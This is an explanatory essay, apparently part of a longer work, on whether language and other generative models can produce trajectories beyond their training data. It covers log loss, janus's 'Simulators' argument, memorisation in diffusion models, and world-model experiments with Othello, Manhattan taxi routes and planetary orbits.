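# Whether generative models can go beyond their training data, and what "out of distribution" means for language models

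## How a generative model is trained and how it produces text

A generative model is a computer program trained on a large collection of examples to produce new examples of the same kind. Language models, which work on text, are the most familiar sort; others make images, video or music, or forecast the weather. Most of what such a model can do comes from its examples, and researchers disagree about how far its output can depart from them. Some think the model only rearranges pieces of its training data. Others think training can recover the rule behind the examples, which the model can then apply to situations the examples never covered, including ones that have never occurred. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what training does and how a program that only makes predictions can write whole texts.

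### Predicting the next token

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model gives each possible next word a probability. In the book's example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The example uses only four candidates for clarity, but a working model assigns probabilities across a vocabulary of many thousands of words.

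Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A preparatory step splits text into tokens before the model receives it. Most English tokens are whole words because English makes up so much of the training data. In one German example from the textbook, 12 words become 27 tokens.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied this kind of prediction around 1950 with a guessing game, to measure how much information a language carries. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it letter by letter from the left. After each wrong guess, the first player supplies the right letter. Players make most of their errors at the beginnings of words, where many continuations are possible, and then guess the rest easily, which shows that the beginnings of words carry more of the information than the later letters.

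In pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next token in text from a large part of the web. Its predictions depend on its parameters, a very long list of adjustable numbers. After each prediction, the training algorithm changes these numbers slightly so that the network would give the correct token a higher probability next time. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

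### Log loss and the true probabilities

The algorithm needs a number for how bad a prediction was. The usual choice is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

If the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all", the textbook's model incurs a loss of 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is 2.53. The loss falls to zero as the probability the model assigns to the actual next word approaches 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

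A small calculation shows a useful property of this penalty. Suppose people follow this phrase with the four words at rates of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Three models make different predictions, and the last column gives each model's average loss over many occurrences of the phrase.

| Prediction | all | the | your | that | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
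| Evenly spread | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Overconfident | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.75 |

A test that counted only correct first guesses would give the overconfident model the same score as the model that gives the true rates, since "all" is the top choice of both and comes up 44 times in 100. Log loss gives the overconfident model a worse score because it incurs a loss of 3.00 on each of the other 56 occasions.

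No set of probabilities can average a log loss below 1.21 here, because log loss is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve its best expected value. *TokenPB* (2026), a paper on checking the actions of robots, gives a short proof using Gibbs' inequality, a classical result. Other scores are also strictly proper. The minimum of 1.21 is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how much the writers vary, so no improvement to the model can reduce it. The amount by which a model's average loss exceeds this minimum (0.54 for the overconfident model) is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

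Training does not require anyone to know the true rates. The algorithm receives only the one word that followed in each text, and averaging over many texts moves the model's predictions toward those rates. The predictions are guaranteed to match the true rates only at the lowest possible loss, and a real model may stop well short of that. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists three conditions that must hold before one can expect a model's predictions to converge on the true probabilities: enough training data, a network flexible enough to represent those probabilities, and training that works well enough to find them.

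### From predictions to whole texts

A program generates text by sampling from the predictor. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "all" if the number is below 0.44, "the" if it is between 0.44 and 0.77, and so on. Then it adds the chosen word to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "So long and thanks for all", the textbook's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. The program repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end.

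A sequence built step by step like this is a trajectory, and a trajectory that a model produces by sampling from its own predictions is a rollout. Two rollouts from the same opening usually differ, because a different first token changes the probabilities for the second. Users can adjust a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At a very low temperature the program nearly always takes the most probable token, so its rollouts no longer reflect the spread of the model's predictions.

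Multiplying next-token probabilities gives the probability of a longer passage. The probability that the model continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This works for documents of any length, and conversely, the probabilities of all whole documents determine every next-token probability. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) bases its analysis on this equivalence. Ignoring the computation required, a model that gets better at predicting single tokens gets better at predicting entire documents by the same amount.

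In training, a language model always continues real text. When it generates text, it continues its own earlier output, so a bad token sampled early on can affect everything after it, and long rollouts can drift away from anything a person would write. Cao and Vempala prove a limit on this drift for recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind most current language models. They consider a checker, a program of bounded size that examines a prompt and the next *k* tokens to decide whether the continuation is real or generated. They show that minimising next-token loss leads to a model whose output no such checker can reliably distinguish from real text, however long the document. The size of the model needed grows with *k* and with the size of the checker.

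The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss a network of a given size can reach. It also applies only to prompts drawn from the training distribution, not to unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

The same loop works on data other than language. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) applies next-token training to jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. A chess model can use moves as tokens. A weather model can predict the atmosphere's state some hours ahead from its present state, then feed that forecast back in to predict further ahead. Some video models also generate their frames in order, but many others start from noise and refine a whole clip together, sampling from a learned distribution without going step by step through time. The training penalty also varies. Weather models that return a single forecast often train on squared error, which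 pushes them toward predicting the average of the possible outcomes rather than a full set of probabilities.

### The training set, the distribution and the process

Arguments about what a model can do "beyond its training data" often go wrong because "data" can mean three things. If someone throws a loaded die sixty times, the training set is the list of sixty results. The training distribution is the six probabilities behind the list, and sixty more throws would give a different list from the same distribution. The generating process is the die with its off-centre weight and the hand that throws it.

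For text, the training set is the files on the developers' disks. The loss that a computer minimises is a sum over this finite collection, as *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes it out, whereas the property of log loss in the table above concerns an average over the distribution. The difference matters because almost every opening of a long document, beyond the first few words, occurs only once in the training set. A model with enough capacity could therefore bring its training loss close to zero by memorising the files and giving a probability of nearly 1 to whatever token came next. It would do very badly on a new document from the same distribution, because it would have put almost no probability on the words that came. Developers therefore keep some text out of training and measure the loss on that.

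The training distribution of a language model is an idealisation that nobody can write down, and it depends on choices that developers make. Developers train open language models mainly on Common Crawl, a series of web snapshots published by a nonprofit, after filtering out duplicates, boilerplate and offensive material. Jurafsky and Martin report that the filters for offensive material often discard harmless texts in African American English, and that authors from the United States and other rich countries wrote a disproportionate share of what remains. As a result, a phrase that people commonly write may be rare in the training data.

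The distribution comes from a generating process, which includes the people who wrote the texts, what they knew, the events they were describing, and the crawlers and filters. A process has a rule that covers more cases than the distribution does. For example, records of the planets contain only the kinds of orbits that planets have, but gravity determines how a body would move from any starting point, including points where no planet has ever been.

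The process that produced a text may also have used information that appears late in the text or not at all. Cao and Vempala use the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A person can easily write sentences like this by choosing two primes, multiplying them and writing the product before the factors. A model that has to predict the next token gets the product first and must factor it. For large enough numbers, no known method can do this in reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

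### Base models and the systems people use

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which most people in 2026 never use. A base model continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is a request. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an early example in which a user asked a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model output "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable prediction, since one exercise often follows another on a web page. A base model can still answer questions if the prompt is suitable. After "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" the most likely continuation is "Charles" and then "Darwin", because the training data contain many pages on which an answer follows a question.

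Developers turn base models into assistants through post-training, the term *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses for the later refinement of a model. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which continues next-word training on a smaller body of curated dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026). Later stages use rewards. In one, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred one. In another, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and training reinforces the correct attempts.

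Developers have since added a stage between pretraining and post-training. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe how NVIDIA prepares models to carry out software tasks by training them for hundreds of billions of extra tokens on material such as code repositories and build logs. Image and video models go through much the same sequence. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compares ten technical reports on leading systems and finds a similar four-stage pipeline in every one, ending with reinforcement learning.

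Instruction tuning, the first step of post-training, still uses log loss, so it pulls the model towards the true probabilities of text in the curated dialogues. Training by reward instead makes high-scoring responses more probable, and the resulting probabilities need not match how often anyone would write a given sentence. The argument that prediction leads a model towards the true rule therefore applies most directly to base models, while most published tests of ability use post-trained ones.

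### Two questions

Even a simple language model can produce new sentences. Jurafsky and Martin print one from a trigram model of Jane Austen, a program that does little more than record which words follow each pair of words in a text. It begins: "You are uniformly charming!" cried he, with a smile of associating. Austen never wrote this sentence, and it stops making sense after a few words. It is harder to produce a new sentence that also follows the rules of the process behind the data. Almost certainly nobody had written this opening before: "The beekeeper's tuba had frozen to the third volume of the tax code, so the auditor". The opening has sensible continuations, and a competent writer could rank them. The first question is whether a model that has learned the rule behind its texts can also rank continuations of sequences that were not in its training set, and how different from that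 set the sequences can be.

The second question is whether a model whose training data contain records only of what happened can give the right probabilities for what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose a user asks a model to continue this: "It is October 1815, four months after Napoleon's victory at Waterloo. In London, the cabinet". Napoleon lost at Waterloo, so no record of that cabinet meeting exists. A language model can imitate the speculations of this type that historians and novelists have written, but what the cabinet would have done is a counterfactual trajectory, the course a process would have taken from conditions that did not occur. Some writers call a language model a simulator, meaning that it can run such a process forward from whatever conditions the prompt sets. Many researchers would call the same prompt out of distribution, a phrase with several competing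 definitions.

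## The argument that a model which learns the rule can produce unseen trajectories

The best-known argument that a model can do both of these things comes from "Simulators", an essay that a writer under the pseudonym janus published in September 2022 after long use of GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI. Janus asked what a language model would become if training could keep lowering its loss. The answer was that it would come to work like a law of physics for text, able to carry forward any situation that a prompt describes. The argument has four steps:

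1. A rule produced the training data. In each situation it fixes the probabilities of what comes next.
2. Only the rule's own probabilities reach the lowest possible log loss, so a model comes closer to the rule as its loss falls.
3. The rule applies to many more starting conditions than the data happen to record.
4. A model that has learned the rule can therefore produce a far larger set of trajectories than its training data contain.

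Janus supports this with a comparison to physics. People worked out the laws of physics from observed trajectories. An observer with unlimited records from every possible starting condition would need no theory, because they could count how often each outcome followed each condition. Real records are limited, but nature is regular, so a short law can replace the enormous table of counts. Anyone who has the law can compute trajectories from any starting condition, including those missing from the records, though if the law is wrong, these trajectories drift steadily away from the real ones. On this account, finding a better theory of physics is the same activity as lowering a predictive loss, and any uncertainty that remains under the best theory comes from chance or from causes the observer cannot see.

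Much of the regularity in text comes from what linguists call systematicity. Words keep their meanings from one sentence to another, so anyone who understands "the dog chased the postman" also understands "the postman chased the dog". A thousand nouns and a hundred verbs make 100 million sentences of this form, and a model that has learned how the words combine can handle sentences missing from its training data. Janus points out that most prompts that GPT-3 continues coherently never occurred as openings in its training data.

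The essay also separates the model, which it calls the simulator, from the people, places and events in the model's output, which it calls simulacra. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a fixed rule, the rule is distinct from a pattern that crawls across the grid. When a student fails an exam, the failure doesn't show a flaw in the laws of physics, even though they governed every movement of the pen. A wrong answer from a base model may likewise reflect the kind of document it is continuing, since predicting a careless writer well means reproducing the mistakes. A different prompt may bring out the right answer. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) applies the distinction to goals. The same model can write a description of a forest, which involves no goals, and then a speech by someone who wants people to recycle.

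### A walk on a ring

A small example shows how the argument works when all its premises hold. A walker starts at a random point on a ring of twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11. At each step, it moves forward by 1 or by 5 with equal probability.

Each position has two possible moves, so the rule consists of 24 transitions, each with a probability of one half. A walk of 20 steps can start in 12 places and branches in two at every step, which makes 12 × 2²⁰ = 12,582,912 different walks. A training set of 10,000 walks covers at most 0.08% of these. But it contains 200,000 steps, so each transition occurs about 8,300 times. A program that only counts moves will usually estimate each probability to within 0.01 of the true value. If it then generates 10,000 walks, about 9,992 will be absent from the training set, and all of those will be walks the real walker could have taken.

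The example can also include conditions that never occurred. Suppose that every training walk starts at position 0, so no record shows a walk that begins at position 7. Walkers still pass through position 7 about 17,000 times, so the program can learn where they go from there and generate a walk that begins there. This is a very small counterfactual trajectory. It assumes that a walker who starts at 7 moves like one who is passing through, which the records cannot confirm, since a rule that treats starting points differently could fit them equally well.

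Counting works here because there are only twelve situations and the data include which one the walker is in. In text, the situation is everything written so far, which rarely occurs twice, so a language model cannot estimate the probabilities by counting. It has to treat different openings as cases of the same situation, and the training data do not label which ones belong together. The argument therefore applies to text only if the model learns useful groupings during training, and systematicity is a reason to think such groupings exist.

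### Many authors instead of one rule

The ring has one walker, but text has many authors, who differ in knowledge, aims and style. The simplest defence of the first premise is that a mixture of rules is also a rule. Suppose a second walker produces half of the training walks and moves by 1 nine times in ten. If a walk opens with three moves of 1, the odds are about 5.8 to 1 that the second walker produced it, and the probability that the next move is also 1 is 0.84. Training with log loss pushes a model towards this probability.

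Neither walker moves by 1 with a probability of 0.84. That figure depends on the mix of walks in the collection. If the second walker had contributed a tenth of the walks instead of half, the best prediction after the same opening would be 0.66, although both walkers would behave as before. The rule behind a body of text also changes when developers add more of one forum or filter out another. It is therefore a law of physics only in a loose sense, since gravity does not change when astronomers record more comets.

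This weakens the argument less than it might seem, because a longer opening gives more evidence about which walker produced it. After ten moves of 1 in a row, the best prediction for the probability of another 1 is 0.899, almost exactly the second walker's rate. A model that predicts the mixture well has to distinguish the two walkers by their moves, and a suitable prompt can then get it to continue as either one. Janus makes the same claim about language models, where the prompt picks out a kind of writer and a kind of scene.

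A more serious difficulty is that texts leave out much of what caused them. The words after "The forecast for Oslo tomorrow is" depend on the weather that week, which the page may not mention. The best possible predictor of the text averages over all the weather consistent with the page, and it could know that average perfectly without knowing how clouds form. Janus acknowledges that most openings contain too little information to determine the real process behind them. The first premise is therefore true of text in the sense that some set of probabilities describes what people wrote after each kind of opening. Those probabilities are a rule about records of the world. To predict them well, a model must learn more of the rule that governs the world itself for some passages than for others.

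### What the lowest training loss would produce

The second premise is true of the training distribution but not of the training set. On the ring, the true rule gives every 20-step walk a probability of 1 in 12,582,912, so its loss on each training walk is 16.35. A program that stores the 10,000 training walks and replays one at random gives each of them a probability of about 1 in 10,000, for a loss of 9.21. That program's loss on almost any new walk is infinite, but its training loss is lower, so pushing the training loss as low as it can go moves a model away from the rule.

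Researchers have worked this out most fully for diffusion models, which generate images and video starting from noise. Developers add noise to training images and train a network to estimate the score, the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable. The model then generates an image by following the estimated score in small steps. The network should learn the score of the distribution that the training images came from, but the training loss is computed only from those images, and *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the true score does not minimise that loss.

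Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, set out what the exact minimiser does. For a noisy image $x$ and training images $y_i$, its score is

$$s_t(x) = \frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_i W_i(x)\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y_i - x\right)$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is 1 when there is no noise and 0 when there is only noise, and $W_i(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is a noisy version of training image $i$ rather than another one. Each term pulls $x$ towards one training image. The closer $x$ comes to that image, the larger its weight and the stronger its pull, so the process ends at an exact copy. A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training images, so diffusion models can make new images only because they do the task imperfectly.

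Kamb and Ganguli then asked how a network can miss the exact minimiser and still produce sensible pictures. They studied convolutional networks, which compute each pixel's change from a small surrounding window, in the same way everywhere in the image. Under these two limits, the best score pulls each patch of the picture towards some patch from the training images, and different parts of the picture can be pulled towards different images. In their simplest case, the training set is one all-black and one all-white image, and the exact minimiser can produce only those two. With windows of 3 × 3 pixels, the constrained version can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

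The theory can be tested because it predicts a specific output for each starting noise. Kamb and Ganguli fitted only the size of the window at each stage, then compared the theory's outputs with those of trained networks on four standard sets of small images. The median r², a measure of agreement whose maximum is 1, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matched network on each set. The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs, which arise because the networks form distant parts of a picture separately. For a network with attention, which links distant parts of an image, the median fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact minimiser. The result weakens the argument that new output shows a model has learned the rule, since these networks make new pictures of trousers without any rule that trousers have two legs.

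In later work, *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) studied when copying begins. They trained networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 small photographs. The networks first made new images, then began to copy after a number of training steps proportional to the number of photographs. Larger networks started copying sooner, but the best images they made before that point were closer to the real distribution. Marion and Wu conclude that large commercial systems mostly avoid copying because developers stop training long before it would begin, and that the open question is what a model learns before then. They caution that their small experiments may not scale. Stopping early also does not prevent all copying, since *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that leading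 image models reproduce a non-negligible fraction of their training images.

A model can fail to copy its training data without having learned the distribution. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, analysed a simplified class of very wide networks and found three phases of training. The model first learns the broad pattern of variation in the data. In the second phase, it drives its training loss to zero with narrow corrections around each training example, while its estimates everywhere else decay to those suited to pure noise. Its output in this phase neither repeats the training data nor resembles them. Copying begins only in the last phase. At best, these networks can generate a bell-curve approximation to the data, so the phases may look different in practical systems. *Smoothing the Score Function to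 Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes deliberately blurring the exact score so that the generation process does not collapse onto single training images.

Language models can also lower their training loss by memorising, but training on each document only once gives some protection against this. The model's loss on a document it has not yet trained on is a fair test on new text, and copying earlier documents does not lower that loss much unless the collection repeats itself. The safest version of the second premise is that a model comes closer to the rule as its loss on new text falls.

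Even then, the loss measures closeness only on average. On the ring, the lowest possible loss is 0.693 per step. A model that scores 0.703 on new walks might give the move of 1 a probability of 0.57 at every position. Or it might be exactly right at eleven positions and give that move a probability of 0.73 at the twelfth. The loss is the same in both cases, although the second model would go badly wrong on walks that start at the twelfth position.

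The counting program on the ring recovers the rule because it is too simple to store walks, which also keeps its training loss far above the minimum. Convolutional networks also fall short of the minimum, but they produce patchworks. What a large language model learns when it falls short depends on its inductive bias, the preference for some solutions over others that its design and training create. The argument in "Simulators" does not establish what that bias is.

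### The dispute over the word "simulator"

Readers of janus's essay have argued about whether "simulator" is the right word. One reviewer accepted that a perfect simulation of the Earth, including the writing of every text on it, would reach the lowest possible loss, but thought GPT-4 could not be doing anything like this because the computation would be enormous. For this reviewer, a simulator works out what a system will do by moving it forward in time, and language models solve many problems in other ways. One example was a hash, a short code that is easy to compute from a message but practically impossible to reverse. If a web page prints the hash before the message, a model cannot predict the message by retracing the steps of the person who made the page. Cao and Vempala give a similar example, in which a product is printed before its factors. The reviewer also compared a model to an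 actor, who plays a character partly by using knowledge that the character lacks.

Several readers replied that the objection looks for the simulation in the wrong place. They said the text is what moves forward in time. Its state is everything written so far, each new token is one step, and the model is the rule that takes the text from one state to the next. How the network computes a single step is a separate matter. On the ring, one program might look up the next position in a table and another might calculate it, and their walks would be indistinguishable. One reader noted a similar contrast in weather forecasting. Traditional programs divide the air into cells and compute the physics of each, while GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, predicts the weather from patterns in past weather with a fraction of the computation.

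The reviewer answered that the word "simulator" then conveys very little. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also moves a game forward state by state. The defenders countered that nobody can give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen and have it continue in his style, because its training selected for winning moves, whereas prediction selects for whatever would actually come next. One of them offered a working rule that a base model will continue a prompt the way the real process most likely to have produced it would. The same commenter granted that this fails where the process drew on information the model cannot compute. The reviewer replied that the rule mostly restates the training task, and complained that the word had led people to conclude that models trained on human writing could never do better than humans. Janus's essay explicitly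 denies that the people who wrote the training data impose such a limit. In a later comment, janus described most of the essay's claims as obvious and thought that readers who found them controversial had misread it.

Some published work makes the stronger claim. Bereska and Gavves define a "simulator hypothesis", under which a text predictor, if training optimises it strongly enough, "will simulate the causal processes underlying the text creation". They suggest that predicting a conversation well may require simulating the thoughts of the people in it. The hash example counts against this as a general claim, because more training does not let a model replay steps that begin with the answer. Log loss is also the same for any two methods that give the same probabilities. The four-step argument therefore supports the weaker reading, that a good enough model produces text like what its sources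 would have produced, by whatever means.

The two readings are equivalent for the ring, since the data record the walker's position directly. They differ for the prompt about Napoleon's victory at Waterloo, because a model that perfectly predicts what people have written about such a victory will repeat their errors. It will give the right probabilities for the London cabinet's decisions only if it has also learned from records of real cabinets and wars how such decisions come about, and uses that knowledge in its continuation.

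## Whether accurate predictions mean the rule was learned: games, maps and orbits

The argument in "Simulators" depends on the model having learned the rule behind its data. The usual evidence is low error on examples held out of training. But those examples come from the same distribution as the training data, so a shortcut that works on nearly all the training examples also works on nearly all the held-out ones.

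Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe an extreme case, a variant of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full, yet it keeps no record of the grid. Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model that correctly lists the possible next moves in every position must be right about every longer sequence too. A model that is right in almost every position has no such guarantee, since two positions can allow the same next moves and differ in which moves are legal only many moves later.

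Researchers therefore look for a world model, an internal representation of the state of a system and of how that state changes. Usage of the term varies widely. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, contrast a narrow sense, a learned function that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action, with a broad one that covers any general-purpose simulator. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that some writers extend it to video generators and even to programs that only choose actions. Besides counting errors, researchers have four main ways of checking for a world model:

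- They can train a probe, a small separate program that takes the activity inside the network as input and outputs the state, such as the position on a board.
- They can edit that activity so that the probe reports a different state, and check whether the network's predictions change to match.
- They can give the model two histories that lead to the same state, and check that it allows the same continuations after both.
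- They can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, on a new task that depends on the rule, and check whether it generalises as the rule would.

### Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between the new disc and another of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have flipped several times.

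In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each token named one of the 60 squares on which players can move. They gave the network no information about the rules or the existence of a board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the top choice of the version trained on random games was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

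To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. The test games were new sequences of moves, although some of their board positions can also arise from the other openings.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover the colour of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of that activity, were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while probes with one extra layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. On an untrained network, probes with the extra layer were wrong on about 26% of squares, so they could not have worked out the board from the moves by themselves.

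A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's activity to change one square of the board that the probe reported. They counted the moves that the network wrongly included or left out, judged by the legal moves on the edited board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is the experiment's strongest evidence for a learned rule, because the network found the legal moves in situations far outside its training data. However, the researchers had to create those situations by editing the network's activity.

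*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later simplified part of this account by showing that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly as "mine", "yours" or "empty", compared with 75% when the labels were colours. Adding a single vector to the network's activity could change a disc in its representation of the board, with an average of 0.10 errors afterwards.

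Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, which a single procedure would not explain. They suggest that simpler cues are sometimes enough to find the legal moves when few squares are empty. Edits to the network's internal representation of the board still worked in the endgame, so it seems to use both the board and simpler cues.

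In 2024, researchers in a training programme led by Nanda studied the network further and found evidence that it works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Their best guess was that it has no compact procedure beyond these rules, though they could not rule one out. A reader of their post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, replied that such a collection may be close to the best possible with this design. The network has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it cannot replay the game one move at a time, as a person would, using one layer for each move.

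A collection of local rules that covers every position gives the same predictions as the rules of Othello. Whether a model that uses such a collection has learned the rule depends on how it behaves where the local rules stop working, which average accuracy over ordinary games hardly measures. Networks can also learn something more like a general procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents the best moves for later turns and that its choice in some positions depends on them. Leela's training rewards good play, however, so this doesn't show that training on prediction alone produces look-ahead.

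### Directions in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues based their main test on taxi journeys in New York, using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "southwest". They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and one on random walks through the streets. No test journey had the same combination of start and destination as a training journey.

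The models did very well by ordinary standards. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal. A probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

The researchers then compared pairs of different routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination, so the same continuations were legal after both. They sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route, and the model passed only if it also gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the other route. The model trained on random walks passed for only half of the states, and the other two models passed for a tenth or less. The random-walk model passed every time when the researchers compared only the next turn, so its errors appeared only further along the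 route.

They also drew the map implied by the generated routes, starting with the real intersections and adding a street only when a route required one. The map from the random-walk model contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. Real routes corrupted at the same error rate produced a map much closer to that of Manhattan, so the error rate alone does not explain the impossible streets.

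To measure the practical effect, the researchers ran a detour test, in which they sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one and let it continue giving directions to the destination. They ran similar tests on the two Othello networks from Li and colleagues, replacing some moves with other legal moves. The table gives the share of pairs that passed the same-state test and the share of journeys or games that stayed valid as the replacements became more frequent.

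| Model and training data | Same-state test | No changes | 1% changed | 10% changed | 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Taxi, shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

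The training data explain much of this pattern. A collection of shortest routes never includes a car that has taken a wrong turn, so a forced detour is unlike anything the model saw in training. Championship players likewise avoid most of the positions that random moves lead to. Random walks and random games go almost anywhere, and the models trained on them handled almost anything. Records of people pursuing goals therefore seem to be worse than random data for learning the rules of a system, even though they produce models that look more skilful.

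The same-state test is also very strict. The random-walk model failed it half the time, and its map of Manhattan was wrong in many places, but it still completed 97% of its journeys when half of its turns were replaced and 74% when three quarters were replaced.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

Three of the same researchers later used physics to test whether a model that learns to predict a system also learns the rule behind it. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from geometry, because each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force, which also applies to falling objects and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn only to predict them, as Kepler could, or would also learn Newton's law.

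Researchers simulated 10 million sequences from solar systems with up to ten planets, and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict a planet's next position. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. When it forecast 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stayed where it was.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

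$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. For our own solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points on each planet's path, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also tried a larger set of 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to summarise the predictions. It returned formulas such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part, and $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula, and none was Newton's.

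As a check, the researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities. It estimated each force by averaging the forces in the two most similar known cases, and symbolic regression on its output recovered Newton's law for all five samples. The data were therefore sufficient for a learner that already had the right quantities.

The researchers obtained all five formulas from the same fine-tuned network by drawing five sets of 1,000 points from its predictions. Vafa and colleagues describe the network as behaving as though it had a different law for each sample. But its predictions may have followed no short formula, and the search may have found a different poor approximation each time. Either way, the network had not learned Newton's law, but only the first interpretation suggests that it contains several laws.

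A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its own orbit, which depends mainly on the mass of its star, so a list of positions contains very little information about one of the quantities in the formula. The researchers allowed for this by supplying two true force values from each test system, leaving only the distance to vary from one point to the next. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which do affect each other's paths. It did no better, and the resulting formula was $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$.

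A network could predict these sequences perfectly without the idea of force, because the simulator produced each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a body's place on its ellipse at any time. A network that had learned this equation could continue the orbit of any planet in any solar system of the same kind, so it could produce trajectories that its training data never contained. It would have no basis for predicting what happens when a rocket fires or another star passes by, although Newton's law covers these cases too. The experiment shows that the network did not learn a force law like Newton's, but it gives less evidence about which rule the network did learn, because the researchers tested its forecasts only on orbits like the ones in training.

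### Fine-tuning on simpler systems

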